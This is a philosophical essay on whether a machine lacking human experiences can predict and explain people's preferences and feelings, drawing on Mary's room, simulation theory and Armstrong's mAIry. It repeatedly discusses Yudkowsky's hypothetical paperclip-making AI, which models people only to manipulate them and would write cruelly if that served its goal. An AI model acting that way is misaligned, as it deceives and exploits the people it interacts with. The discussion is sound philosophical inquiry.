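# Can a machine interpret human preferences and feelings without sharing the experiences behind them?

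## The question and the argument behind it

One way people work out what someone else likes or feels is to ask how they would respond themselves. Computer systems now make similar judgments when they recommend meals or answer messages from people in distress. Whether a machine can do this well without having human experiences is a question in both the philosophy of mind and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want.

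Suppose a machine has to choose a bedroom wall colour and an evening meal for a woman it has never met, and reply to her message that her father has died. Assume it has never seen a colour, tasted food or lost anyone, but has a great deal of text about all three and perhaps a few records about her. A human decorator, cook or letter-writer who had never met her would also lack information about her, but each of them has seen colours, eaten dinner and been sad. Does that difference matter, and if so, can more information make up for it?

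### Terms

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a lemon tastes to the person tasting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as the qualities that a person can find by introspection and that together make up what it is like to have an experience. Some twentieth-century philosophers tied the word to "sense data", mental objects that supposedly stand between the perceiver and the world, and doubts about sense data led to doubts about qualia. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the word is no longer tied to that theory. A person can agree that lemons taste a certain way without believing in sense data.

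Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. It is only one aspect of how an experience feels. A dish can taste much the same as it did last week but no longer give any pleasure. Many writers treat valence as part of what makes a creature sentient. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, for example, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) take sentience to be roughly consciousness together with valenced experience.

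A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not it shows in what the person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) similarly defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". A preference can differ from valence. The woman may enjoy curry more than plain rice and still prefer the rice tonight because her stomach is upset. Preferences also depend on purposes. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to light a fire or build a shelter. An interpreter who knew everything about wood and bricks would still need to know her purpose to tell which she prefers.

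In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a rival definition that would remove much of the problem. He defined preferences in terms of choice and dropped all reference to mental states. If he were right, a complete record of what the woman would choose would be a complete record of her preferences, and a machine could in principle have all of it without tasting anything. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and most now treat a preference as something in the mind that choices express, sometimes badly. Even on Samuelson's definition, replying to the bereaved woman would remain a problem, because the machine would have to know how she feels.

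Sometimes there is no preference to find. The woman may never have compared ochre with sage green. She may have a ranking that a minute's thought would reveal, or her thinking could go either way. In the second case, no interpreter, human or machine, can be right in advance, and it would be unfair to blame a machine's wrong guess on its lack of eyes.

External information is everything an interpreter can learn about an experience without having it: descriptions, ratings, choices, facial expressions and brain measurements. Its quality varies widely. Around 1900 the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should use only rankings because they had no accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure. Measurements of the thing experienced can also mislead. Suppose a drinker has a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup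 before. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so has no preference between them, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. A machine given the sugar content of every cup and told that a single grain never matters to her might conclude that all thousand were equally good. It would be missing a fact about tasting, that differences too small to notice add up to one she does notice. In this case the error is easy to correct by asking her to compare the first cup with the last.

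Whether AI systems have experiences of any kind is unsettled. Kaiser and Enderby write that the question has no empirical answer for language models, the systems behind chatbots. The models they tested consistently denied being sentient, but Berg and colleagues (2025) found that prompts directing models to attend to their own processing tended to produce reports of subjective experience. Shiller and colleagues (2026) combined many theories of consciousness in one probabilistic framework and concluded that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively. The argument here therefore applies only if a machine lacks human experiences, whatever other experiences it may have.

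### Predicting, explaining and sharing

"Interpret" can mean at least three things. One is to predict a response, that is, to say in advance what a person will choose or how she will feel. The prediction can be fairly loose. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* notes that people who imagine themselves in another's place typically stop once they know which options would and would not attract the other person. That is probably enough for the bedroom wall, since nobody needs to name the exact shade she would have picked.

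Explaining a response means saying why it happens. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. Those two facts about his mind explain why he has just left the house and also let us predict where he is going. But a machine might correctly predict that the woman will like pale green, because most people who bought her brand of bed linen did, without having any idea why she likes it. The lack of an explanation matters when circumstances change. If she likes pale green because it brightens a dark room, the prediction will fail when she moves to a sunny flat, and the machine could not foresee this from the linen data.

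To share a response is to have a similar one oneself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, separates this from prediction in his essay *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). He uses "empathy" for predicting another mind by making one's own brain behave like it, and "sympathy" for also smiling when the other person smiles and wincing when she winces. As an example of prediction without sympathy, he imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips but which needs people's cooperation. It predicts how they will react and does whatever makes them well disposed towards it, much as someone might learn which levers on a machine to pull. Such a system could write the bereaved woman a reply that consoled her without feeling any sadness about her father. It would be just as ready to write something cruel if that produced more paperclips.

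The question worth debating is whether a machine can predict and explain human preferences and feelings. If interpreting them meant sharing them, a machine without human experiences would fail by definition, and there would be nothing to investigate. The claim that a machine cannot know what grief is like may seem to settle whether it can tell what a grieving person would want to read, but these are separate questions.

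### The argument in five premises

The case against the machine runs as follows.

1. Descriptions of an experience leave something out.
2. People predict each other partly by using their own responses, and this saves them information.
3. A machine without those responses must get that information from outside.
4. What anyone can give it from outside is incomplete or ambiguous.
5. An interpreter is unreliable where its information is missing.

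The argument combines claims from several authors, not all of whom would accept its conclusion. Daniel Friedrich's *AI safety and consciousness research* (2023), a list of ideas collected on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to stating the whole argument. One item is that ethics or consciousness might be an area where an AI cannot make progress "because it lacks some information we get from consciousness".

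Two different conclusions can be drawn from these premises. The weak one is that the machine needs more information than a person would need for the same task, and premises 2 and 3 are enough to support it. According to what philosophers call simulation theory, someone who can use her own responses to simulate other people's has, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "no need to store general information about what makes people tick". A neighbour choosing the woman's dinner does not need a table of how people react to very salty food, because she can imagine eating it. A machine that cannot taste has to get that information from somewhere else. Yudkowsky thinks the person's advantage is enormous. In *Sympathetic Minds* he claims that someone who studied brains from scratch, as one might study gravity or a car, would not hit on good hypotheses within a lifetime, and that people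 manage only because each has a similar brain to try things out on.

The word "extra" depends on premise 2. If people predicted each other entirely from learned regularities, the neighbour would need the table too, and the machine would be at no disadvantage.

The weak argument, however, does not need Premise 1. Even if words could capture an experience perfectly, a machine that had never tasted salt would know nothing about salty food until it had the words. So a reader who thinks there is nothing mysterious about qualia can still accept the weak conclusion.

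The conclusion is also modest, because the extra information a machine needs could still be plentiful. Despite what he says about brains, Yudkowsky expects an AI to do without empathy and model the other mind directly, as "a hypothesis like any other hypothesis, just a little bigger". Whether the hypothesis would be only a little bigger, and how much of the information it needs is already available in text and records, are empirical questions.

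The strong conclusion is that no amount of external information makes the machine reliable. A reliable machine is right often enough, can identify when it is likely to be wrong, and stays right in cases unlike those it has already seen. The strong conclusion depends on premises 4 and 5 as well as premise 3, and premise 4 can be true in two ways.

Outside information might be incomplete. If premise 1 is right that every description of an experience leaves out how it feels, then adding descriptions never supplies the feeling. Mary, the colour scientist in a famous thought experiment, has never seen red. Friedrich's list includes the possibility that even an infinitely intelligent Mary would feel convinced that she was missing nothing. That would make her less reliable, because reliability includes knowing when one is likely to be wrong.

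The information might instead be ambiguous, and this version of the argument does not need premise 1. Philosophers speak of underdetermination when the available evidence fits several incompatible accounts equally well. The woman who has ordered mushroom risotto nine times may love mushrooms or may dislike everything else on the menu, and a tenth order would not show which. Friedrich raises a version of the same worry about language models. A model that imitates people will talk as if it understood consciousness, but it might be relying on a mistaken concept, such as the idea that consciousness is whatever happens when people report on their own neural algorithms.

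Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, comes closest to asserting the strong conclusion, although his subject is motives and he does not rely on qualia. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* (2020), he argues that the human ability to read motives evolved and could not be derived from pure logic. If people met aliens, he argues, each side would probably misjudge the other's motives "no matter how much information either of us had". In a later post, *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, he considers whether data alone could teach such an ability. The comparison with aliens may overstate the difficulty for a machine, because an AI system trained on human writing starts with millions of examples of people interpreting one another, which aliens would lack.

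The strong argument is incomplete as it stands, because something can be missing from a description without affecting the task. If the woman has rated pale green nine out of ten every time, in every kind of light, the machine can paint the wall without knowing how pale green looks to her. Premise 5 holds only where the missing part affects what she will choose or how she will react to what the machine writes. It also cannot mean that any gap makes an interpreter unreliable, since the neighbour has never had the woman's experiences either. Armstrong grants that people sometimes misinterpret one another. The fair comparison is with a person doing the same job for a stranger. The strong conclusion then needs a gap that affects the task, that people do not have, and that no further information can close.

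An obvious reply, from Friedrich's own list, is that a very capable AI would presumably notice that experience is central to how people think about ethics, and could then employ humans to fill in what it was missing. It might pay ten people to taste the meal, for example. The rejoinder is that a machine has to know something is missing before it thinks of hiring anyone, which is the confident Mary's problem again. That rejoinder seems weak for food, since every recipe book mentions taste, but it is stronger for feelings that people rarely write down.

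### Whether experience matters that much

How serious a failure would be depends partly on what one thinks human values are about. According to *AI safety and consciousness research*, what people want a machine to work out for them is "likely deeply connected to optimising the contents of our consciousness". On that view, a machine that misunderstands experience misunderstands what it is supposed to promote. A failure would also be a problem for a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, summarised by Friedrich, that people should give a well-meaning superintelligence only vague instructions about values and trust it to correct them on closer examination. The proposal assumes that the machine can find out what it was not told, which it cannot do if the strong conclusion is true of values.

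By contrast, the investor Albert Wenger calls consciousness "mostly a red herring" when it comes to the danger that AI systems will dominate people. In *Why AI Consciousness Matters* (2026), a post on his blog Continuations, he argues that goals emerge wherever a population replicates, mutates and undergoes selection, as viruses do, so a thing can have goals without being conscious, contrary to what many people assume. He does think consciousness matters a great deal for how people ought to treat AI systems.

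Wenger and Friedrich disagree less than they seem to. Wenger writes about whether a machine's own consciousness affects what it does, while Friedrich writes mostly about human consciousness as something the machine has to interpret correctly. A machine with no inner life might behave impeccably and still need some knowledge of grief to answer the woman's message.

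## Knowing about an experience and having it

The case against the machine starts from the premise that descriptions of an experience leave something out. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the best-known argument for this premise in 1982. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies colour vision through a black-and-white monitor. She learns all the physical facts about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky, including how light on the retina leads to someone saying "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that some information is not physical, and that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

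In a 2022 survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82% of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red.

Thomas Nagel had argued for a similar limit in 1974, using the example of bats, which find their way by sonar. He argued that a person could know every objective fact about a bat's sonar and still not know what it is like to perceive with it. Objective facts, in his sense, are those that creatures with quite different senses can all understand. Nagel thought nobody yet understood how physicalism could be true, but he did not think his argument refuted it.

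In 1958, Herbert Feigl came closer to asking whether anyone could predict what people or bats will do, a question Jackson and Nagel did not ask. He imagined a Martian, entirely without compassion or piety, watching a ceremony to commemorate the armistice. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the Martian could predict and explain everything the humans did, including what they said. It would still lack the kind of imagery and empathy that depends on having had such feelings oneself. The Martian is in much the same position as the paperclip-making AI that could console the bereaved woman without feeling any sadness.

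Mary can do for colours what the Martian does for ceremonies. "Physical" information in Jackson's story is very broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it includes the whole network of causes linking light, brain processes and behaviour, and even the results of psychological experiments, so long as Mary can state them without words for how things feel. If most people would choose pale green over mustard yellow for a bedroom, Mary knows that before she has seen either colour. Philosophers disagree about what she gains when she leaves, but the important question for the machine is whether lacking it would have made any of her predictions wrong.

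### What Mary gains

Jackson's own answer was that Mary learns a new, non-physical fact. Whether she needs that fact to predict what people do depends on whether it has physical effects. In *Seeing Red* (2011), a blog post on Mary's case, the pseudonymous writer orthonormal points out a dilemma. If the look of red is not physical but has physical effects, such as making Mary exclaim when she sees an apple, scientists should expect to find violations of physical law inside the brain, and orthonormal thinks few philosophers would bet on that. If it has no physical effects, it has never influenced anyone's choice of paint, and Mary can ignore it when she predicts what people will buy.

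Physicalists can also accept that Mary learns a new fact. Alex Moran, in *Grounding physicalism and the knowledge argument* (2023), argues that the fact about what red is like still counts as physical because more basic physical facts wholly account for it. Mary would then not have known some physical facts while she was in her room, but she knew the basic ones and could presumably have predicted from them what people would do.

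David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary gains abilities, but learns no fact, when she first sees colour. Nemirow held that someone who knows how to imagine seeing red knows what red is like, and that there is nothing more to know. Lewis listed abilities to remember, imagine and recognise experiences, and in 1983 he included "abilities to predict one's behavior by imaginative experiments". This last item is the strongest support here for the case against the machine, because it means that Mary lacks a method of prediction. Someone who has seen orange can picture an orange kitchen to judge whether she would tire of it, while Mary has to calculate the answer.

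If her knowledge is complete, she can calculate the right answer anyway, but if it isn't, the missing ability could put her at a disadvantage. Suppose an ordinary colour scientist who sees only in black and white has data on how people react to 500 shades, and a client asks about a different shade. The scientist has to extrapolate from the data, but the client's neighbour, who sees in colour, can look at the paint chip.

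Janet Levin objected to Lewis that seeing an unfamiliar colour also gives a person information, such as which other colours it resembles and how it affects her other mental states. This information can help with practical choices, such as choosing curtains. Michael Tye replied that Lewis can accept this, because the ability account requires only that any such facts can also be learned in some other way. This reply works easily for Mary, because the thought experiment stipulates that she already has all the information she could get in other ways. A machine can learn about the resemblances without seeing the colour only if somebody has measured them and written them down.

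Earl Conee argued against the ability account with the case of Martha, who is very good at visualising shades she has never seen when they lie between two that she has. Someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine cherry red whenever she likes, but according to Conee she does not know what it is like until she actually imagines it. He meant this to show that having an ability is not the same as knowing what an experience is like. The example also shows that a short description can be useful to someone who has had related experiences. Martha could probably say whether a cherry-red cushion would clash with her sofa, but the same description would be much less useful to someone who had never seen any shade of red.

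Conee proposed that Mary gains acquaintance, which he considered a third kind of knowledge besides knowing facts and knowing how to do things. Being acquainted with a quality means being aware of it in the most direct way possible, which for the look of red means seeing red. On his view, Mary already knew under what conditions normal perceivers have red experiences, so her predictions would have been as good before her release as afterwards.

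Most physicalists who discuss Mary say that she gains a new concept for a fact she already knew. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, even though both are Venus and the fact is the same. Likewise, Mary already knew all about experiences of red in scientific terms, and after her release she can also think of them as "experiences like this". Brian Loar thought the new concept was an ability to recognise the experience while having it.

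Philosophers use another comparison to show how an old fact under a new concept can matter in practice. John is in Amsterdam and knows that John is in Amsterdam, but he has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. He may know every fact about people's locations, yet he will go looking for the Grand Canal. His ignorance ruins his own plans, though he would answer correctly if asked where John was. Mary's ignorance seems to be similar. Her statements about what other people see and choose can all be right. She would have trouble only if she had to use her own eyes, for example to pick the red cushion out of an unlabeled pile.

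Daniel Dennett thought Mary could do even that. He imagined someone trying to trick her on her release by showing her a bright blue banana. She says at once that it is the wrong colour, because she already knows how blue and yellow things affect a nervous system and can identify the colour from her own reactions. Many philosophers doubt this. Others accept it but reply that if she now forms new beliefs about how blue looks, her earlier knowledge must have been incomplete. The dispute matters little for prediction, since Mary could have pointed an instrument at the banana while still in her room, read off the wavelengths and reached the same verdict. A computer can do something similar with a camera.

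Someone who has had an experience can also be wrong about other people's. Martine Nida-Rümelin's character Marianna leaves her black-and-white room for a house full of abstract paintings and oddly coloured furniture, with no bananas and no view of the sky. She now sees colours but does not know which is which. Shown a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, she may guess that the sky looks to other people the way the red slide looks to her. She could not have made that mistake in the black-and-white room, because she could not have had the thought. She needs external information to correct it, which she gets by looking at the sky that other people call blue.

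Derek Ball and Michael Tye went further and denied that Mary must see red to have the concept of red experience. They argued that she already had it in her room because she belonged to a community that uses the word, much as a person can discuss elms without being able to tell one from a beech. Torin Alter replied that borrowing a concept is different from mastering it, and that Mary gains mastery when she sees red. A machine trained on text would at best borrow such concepts. It could say many true things with them, but it would depend on people to tell it when it had misapplied them.

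### Being in a state

Jenann Ismael and Carlo Rovelli (2025), in *A response to Mary*, accept that no textbook would teach Mary everything about red and argue that physicalists should have expected this. If everything is physical, so is knowledge, and Mary's knowledge of what happens in other people's brains is a state of her own brain. Seeing red, or having seen it, puts her brain in a different state. They compare her to a computer that checks whether other computers are broken. The computer may have all the information there is about breakage without being broken, and when it does break, it enters a state that this information had not put it in.

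Ismael and Rovelli's second example is a room full of small robots, each with a light bulb on top. When a robot reaches a place on the floor called the red spot, its bulb comes on and stays on. Every robot tracks the positions of all the robots and records which bulbs are lit, including its own. Ismael and Rovelli define a robot as "knowing what it is like" to be at the spot if it has been there. A robot named Mary can therefore have a complete record of the room and still not know what it is like to be at the spot. When she rolls onto it, her bulb comes on and she learns something in the defined sense. Both before and after this, she can correctly report which robots have been there.

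*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) criticises the idea that minds are computations, but it agrees that knowing everything about how colour vision functions does not put Mary in the state of seeing red. So people with quite different views about machine consciousness support the distinction between knowing about a state and being in it.

The distinction may not explain why Mary seems to learn something. A commenter on *Seeing Red* objected that it would make experience a strange exception. Nobody thinks a physicist has to undergo nuclear fusion to know all about it, or that a botanist would learn more about photosynthesis by doing it. Being in the state seems to add to what one knows only when the state is an experience. This is a fair objection to the robot example, where a lit bulb counts as knowledge only by definition. But it doesn't help the case against the machine, because even if experience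 is a unique way of knowing, the robot without a lit bulb still makes no mistakes about the others.

*Seeing Red* also suggests why words leave experiences out. If Mary had never counted more than 100 objects and one day counted 113 sheep, she would not exclaim "Oh, so that's what 113 looks like!" Counting large numbers is a conscious process that people can put into words. Seeing red depends mostly on unconscious processing, and orthonormal hypothesises that the part of the mind that uses language cannot access it. If so, people's descriptions of their experiences are incomplete partly because they cannot inspect their own minds well. Brain measurements or careful tests of which colours people can tell apart might then recover some of what people cannot say.

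### Armstrong's artificial Marys

Stuart Armstrong, the alignment researcher who doubted that anyone could learn to read alien motives, applied the Mary thought experiment to machines in two blog posts. The first, from 2016, describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that get more of them. No rewards are coming through this agent's reward channel. It may know everything about itself, the world and other agents, including their reward channels. It can watch them receive rewards and may even be able to increase or cut off those rewards. But no amount of this knowledge makes a reward come through its own channel, even when an identical agent next to it is getting plenty.

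Rewards seem closer to pleasure than to colour, so Armstrong also described an agent with certain subroutines that start only when it receives a particular stimulus, such as red light. The agent can know in advance exactly what the subroutines will change, but it does not enter that state until the light arrives. Even perfect knowledge of a mental state does not put you in it. Armstrong expressed this in informal notation, with □ for "knowing all about", X for seeing red and Y for the experience of seeing red. Neither □(X→Y), knowing all about how seeing red leads to the experience, nor □Y, knowing all about the experience itself, gives you Y.

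The silent agent clearly shows that an interpreter can know what others enjoy without being able to enjoy things itself. It could supply its neighbours with reward indefinitely without ever getting any.

Armstrong's longer post, *mAIry's room* (2019), starts with two agents, A and B, that can each see both agents' rewards. Both are versions of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. A treats its own reward quite differently from B's. It would give up some reward now for information that brings it more later, but never to increase B's. It would give up all knowledge of B's reward for the tiniest expected gain in its own. It would also turn down perfect knowledge of how to have maximised its reward if that meant losing the reward itself. Armstrong thinks it would go too far to call these rewards qualia, but he sees a resemblance to pleasure and pain, which people do not treat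 as pure information either.

He then moves to a more realistic learner. A temporal-difference learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward to expect from each situation s. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it compares the outcome with its estimate. Leaving out any discount for rewards that lie further in the future, the error is

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s).

The agent then corrects its estimates for the situation it has just left and for earlier ones. The estimate for a situation k steps further back changes by α × λ^k × δ, where α sets the speed of learning and λ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the correction with each step back. Suppose all the estimates are zero, α is 0.1, λ is 0.5, and the agent receives an unexpected reward of 10. The estimate for the last situation rises by 1, the one before by 0.5, the one before that by 0.25, and so on.

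If the 10 goes to the other agent instead, the learner receives the number only as part of its description of the new situation. Unless the number carries information about the learner's own future rewards, δ is zero and no estimate changes. A reward to the learner itself, by contrast, changes variables throughout the system, and Armstrong compares this to the involuntary rewiring that extreme pleasure or pain causes in people. These changes happen even when the learner expected that it might receive a large reward.

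The last machine is mAIry, a neural network that has never received purple as an input. It knows all about light, cameras and neural networks. It has located the node in itself whose activation above some threshold would count as having seen purple, and it can predict what would activate that node and which of its connection weights would then change. In Armstrong's first case, mAIry can modify itself freely, so it can activate the node and make the changes in advance, which for a human would be something like performing brain surgery on oneself. Nothing new happens when it later sees a purple flower. In his second case, mAIry cannot modify itself, so the flower activates the node for the first time and causes a wave of weight changes. mAIry predicted all of these changes but could not make them beforehand or stop them once it saw the flower. Armstrong calls this mAIry's "wow" moment.

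Armstrong concludes that qualia are real and distinct from pure information, but entirely physical. His analogy does not establish this much, because nothing in it shows that a wave of weight changes feels like anything. Someone who shares Jackson's intuition can say that mAIry's weights change without any experience of red. This objection does not affect Armstrong's more modest claim. A plainly physical system can predict a change in itself perfectly and still undergo something new when the change happens, so the same pattern in Mary is not evidence of anything non-physical.

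These examples have a different weakness when applied to a machine that has to interpret people. Armstrong's agents can see each other's rewards directly, and mAIry can inspect its own nodes, but anyone who wants to know how much the woman enjoyed her curry has to infer it from her words, her face and what she orders next time.

### Knowing the theory and getting the prediction right

The whole debate about Mary has the same weakness, because Jackson's story assumes that her predictions are correct. *A generic model of consciousness* (2024) distinguishes a Mary who understands the theory of colour vision from one who can also predict the real world perfectly, which is impossible for all practical purposes. A Mary who only understands the theory is no stranger than an expert on projectiles who knows every equation for the flight of a dart but may still miss the board.

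Real interpreters are therefore like the dart thrower. The knowledge argument gives good reason to think that descriptions leave something out, on most accounts of what that is. It does not show that the omission causes mistakes, since Mary makes none. But a real machine may not do as well as Mary, because it has only some of the facts, and those it lacks may include ones that people learn by looking or tasting. Researchers have tested whether blind people's knowledge of colour suffers in this way.

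In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem* (2025), the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert presents a thought experiment about people with incomplete knowledge of the sights and sounds around them. Bob has gone completely deaf and wears sunglasses that display written descriptions of whatever their microphones pick up. He reads what people say and answers normally, and he remarks on a noisy motorbike or mentions that the radio is playing one of his favourite songs. Alice has gone blind and wears sunglasses that murmur descriptions of the scene into her ears, and she compliments a friend on her new haircut. Schubert calls them sensory mimics because they have none of the sensations that their behaviour suggests. He concludes that symbolic information can in principle be enough for intelligent responses to sights and sounds.

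Schubert contrasts his mimics with real people who respond to things they cannot consciously see. In blindsight, which usually follows damage to part of the visual cortex, a person may insist that she sees nothing and yet post a card through an angled slot. But people with blindsight respond to what is in front of them far less well than sighted people do. The mimics do better because Schubert assumes that their glasses supply much the same facts as working ears or eyes would.

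That assumption is generous for preferences. A caption reading "slow piano ballad, female singer" lets Bob say what is on the radio, but it is probably not enough for him to tell whether his sister would want to hear the song again. Bob could also hear once, so he has favourite songs he remembers enjoying and can fill out a caption from memory. A machine with the same captions would have no such memories, so a Bob who had been deaf from birth would be a better test.

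### Putting a value on an experience in advance

L. A. Paul has used Mary's predicament to argue that people cannot work out what some experiences would be worth to them before having them. Her examples in *Transformative Experience* (2014) include tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, for the first time and, more significantly, having a child. According to the usual theory of rational choice, a person should give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. But sometimes the value depends on what living through the outcome would be like. If the outcome is unlike anything in their life so far, they cannot know this, for the same reason that Mary cannot know what red is like, so they cannot give it a value. Parenthood adds another difficulty because it may change what they care about, and it is unclear whether they should choose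 by their present preferences or by the ones they would end up with.

One reply is that she could ask some of the millions of people who have eaten durian or raised children how it went. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has argued that someone can learn from others that having a child would be good for her, without knowing what it will be like. Paul objects that other people may differ from the person deciding, and that someone who let their reports settle the matter would give up choosing by her own view of how she wants to live.

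Paul's worry about choosing for oneself may be a good one, but it has no bearing on accuracy, because a machine predicting whether the woman will like durian is not deciding how to live. Paul's other worry, that people differ, applies to human advisers as well as the machine. A neighbour who loves durian knows how it tastes to her, but that is only one person's report. A machine with the verdicts of ten thousand first-time tasters, some of whom share the woman's other tastes, could well make a better prediction. If an experience is so new that no one has had it, there is no testimony to use, and the woman, the neighbour and the machine are all guessing.

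### Pearce and Yudkowsky on suffering

In 2013, users of the forum LessWrong argued at length about whether a mind without pain could comprehend suffering. The argument took place in the comments under *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a guide to the theory of rational choice that the user crazy88 co-wrote. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to phase out involuntary suffering by biological means, began by objecting to its example of a woman named Jane who chooses a hamburger. He thought Jane was irrational because she ignored the cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat slit. The discussion soon turned to Eliezer Yudkowsky's paperclip-making AI.

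Pearce doubted that such a system could be superintelligent, because if it had not grasped what agony is like, it was ignorant of a fundamental feature of the world. In a reply to the user ArisKatsaris, included in his collected comments, *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he wrote that understanding involves much more than "mere formal modelling and prediction". In his view, someone who does not know what echolocation is like does not understand bats, however well they predict bats' behaviour. He also found it hard to see how anyone could understand extreme distress and remain indifferent to it, which raises the separate question of whether feeling is needed for caring.

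Yudkowsky answered that an agent could fully understand happiness, in the sense of modelling, predicting and manipulating it, without having anything like pleasure or pain. It would know how much Pearce wanted to be happy and why he wrote papers about how hard happiness is to describe, and nothing it later discovered about happiness would surprise it. On Yudkowsky's view, knowledge is whatever narrows down the possible states of the universe, and the paperclip-maker would have no possibilities left to rule out. If Pearce defined knowledge as requiring one mind to share another's states, then humans also could never know what it is like to want paperclips above all else.

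The user wedrifid, defending Yudkowsky, said the AI could understand creatures that feel pain but would bother only if this led to more paperclips. Pearce replied that this argument relied heavily on the word "could". He was right that being able to understand such creatures is not the same as understanding them, but an AI that needed people's cooperation would have good reason to use that ability.

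Another user, CCC, questioned whether humans share one experience of pain, and mentioned not being at all disturbed by the needle when giving blood. Pearce granted that people vary but insisted that some experiences are bad for everyone, since no one enjoys uncontrollable panic. If that is true, a machine could learn it from people's reports. Pearce also observed that a masochist who watches a video of someone being hurt against their will may misjudge the victim's state, because his own pleasure affects how he sees it. Pearce was arguing that understanding requires an accurate copy of the other person's experience, but the example also shows that an interpreter who relies on his own feelings can be misled by them.

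Pearce and Yudkowsky mostly disagreed about what to call understanding. Pearce did not name a prediction about people that the paperclip-maker would get wrong, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it would share people's feelings. If understanding means being able to predict and explain, Yudkowsky has the stronger argument, provided the machine has the complete model he assumes.

The user Kawoomba argued that, under that model, predicting a suffering person with almost no error might require the AI to run a subroutine that worked just as the person's mind does, so something inside the AI would be suffering after all. The reply was that a prediction can take a shortcut. Goodstein sequences in mathematics can grow enormous, but they always end at zero, so a program that prints 0 gives the right final value without computing any of the steps. Nobody has proved a similar theorem about how people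 react to bad news. A machine that predicts grief by shortcut has to learn the shortcut from cases, and it may fail for a person unlike the ones it learned from.

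## Using one's own mind as a model of others

A machine that learns from past cases how people react to bad news is using theory-based inference. It predicts a response from learned regularities without producing that response in itself. A neighbour who imagines eating the woman's dinner is using simulation. She puts herself in the woman's situation and uses her own response to predict the woman's. Premises 2 and 3 of the case against the machine are that people need less information about each other because they can simulate each other, and that a machine has to get this information from outside. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how much people simulate each other. Researchers have also studied people who cannot simulate a particular experience because they have never had it.

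### Simulation and theory

The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* describes two accounts of how people understand others. According to the theory theory, people use a naive psychological theory to infer what others think and feel from their behaviour and surroundings, and then to predict what they will do. Simulation theorists hold that people instead commonly try to reproduce the other person's state in their own minds.

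Suppose the woman has had an upset stomach all day, and the neighbour is wondering whether to bring her a spicy curry. To simulate her, the neighbour imagines feeling queasy and ignores that she herself is well and hungry. She then lets her own mind respond to the imagined curry, and finds the idea revolting. Finally, she attributes this response to the woman and predicts that she will refuse the curry. The neighbour can make this prediction without knowing why nausea makes spicy food unappealing.

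To make the same prediction from theory, she would recall that people with upset stomachs usually avoid spicy food and apply the rule to the woman. Someone who had never felt sick could do this just as well if somebody had told her the rule.

Alvin Goldman, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, the philosophers who did most to develop simulation theory, disagreed about the details. Suppose a neighbour wants to know how a woman feels about a curry. In Goldman's version, the neighbour imagines being the woman, notices her own imagined disgust, recognises it as disgust and ascribes it to the woman. Gordon thought the neighbour didn't need to inspect her own mind. She imagines being the woman, and from the woman's point of view the curry looks revolting. Heal limited her claim to reasoning. If the woman believes that the shop shuts at six and that it is now ten to six, the neighbour can work out what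 the woman will conclude by thinking about the shop herself. Heal doubted that anyone has a theory good enough to predict which of a person's many beliefs that person will treat as relevant.

A machine that can reason about shop hours can simulate the woman in Heal's sense, but if it has nothing like disgust, it cannot simulate her reaction to the curry in Goldman's sense. The argument that a machine must share human experiences to interpret preferences and feelings therefore depends on the claim that people simulate each other's tastes and feelings. Evidence that they simulate each other's reasoning does not support it.

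The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik defended the theory theory, comparing children to scientists who revise their theories of the mind as evidence comes in. In one kind of experiment, a child opens a sweet box and finds pencils inside. When asked what another child will think is in the closed box, three-year-olds often say pencils. Many also say pencils when asked what they had thought before opening it. Gopnik argued that if children understood others by consulting their own minds, they should get their own beliefs right first. This is good evidence about how children understand beliefs, but it leaves open whether a child who has bitten a lemon uses that experience to predict that her brother will pull a face when he bites one.

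Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols raised another objection. If people used their own minds as models, they should be able to predict even responses that nobody has a theory about, because their own minds would respond the same way. Yet the results of psychology experiments often surprise people. For example, people who pick their own lottery ticket tend to want much more money to sell it than people who are given one, and few people foresee this. Simulation theorists replied that imagining picking a ticket is too different from actually picking one to trigger the response. They may be right, but then simulation can fail whenever imagining a situation is a poor substitute for being in it.

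Most philosophers who work on the question now think that people both simulate and theorise. Premise 2 needs no more than this.

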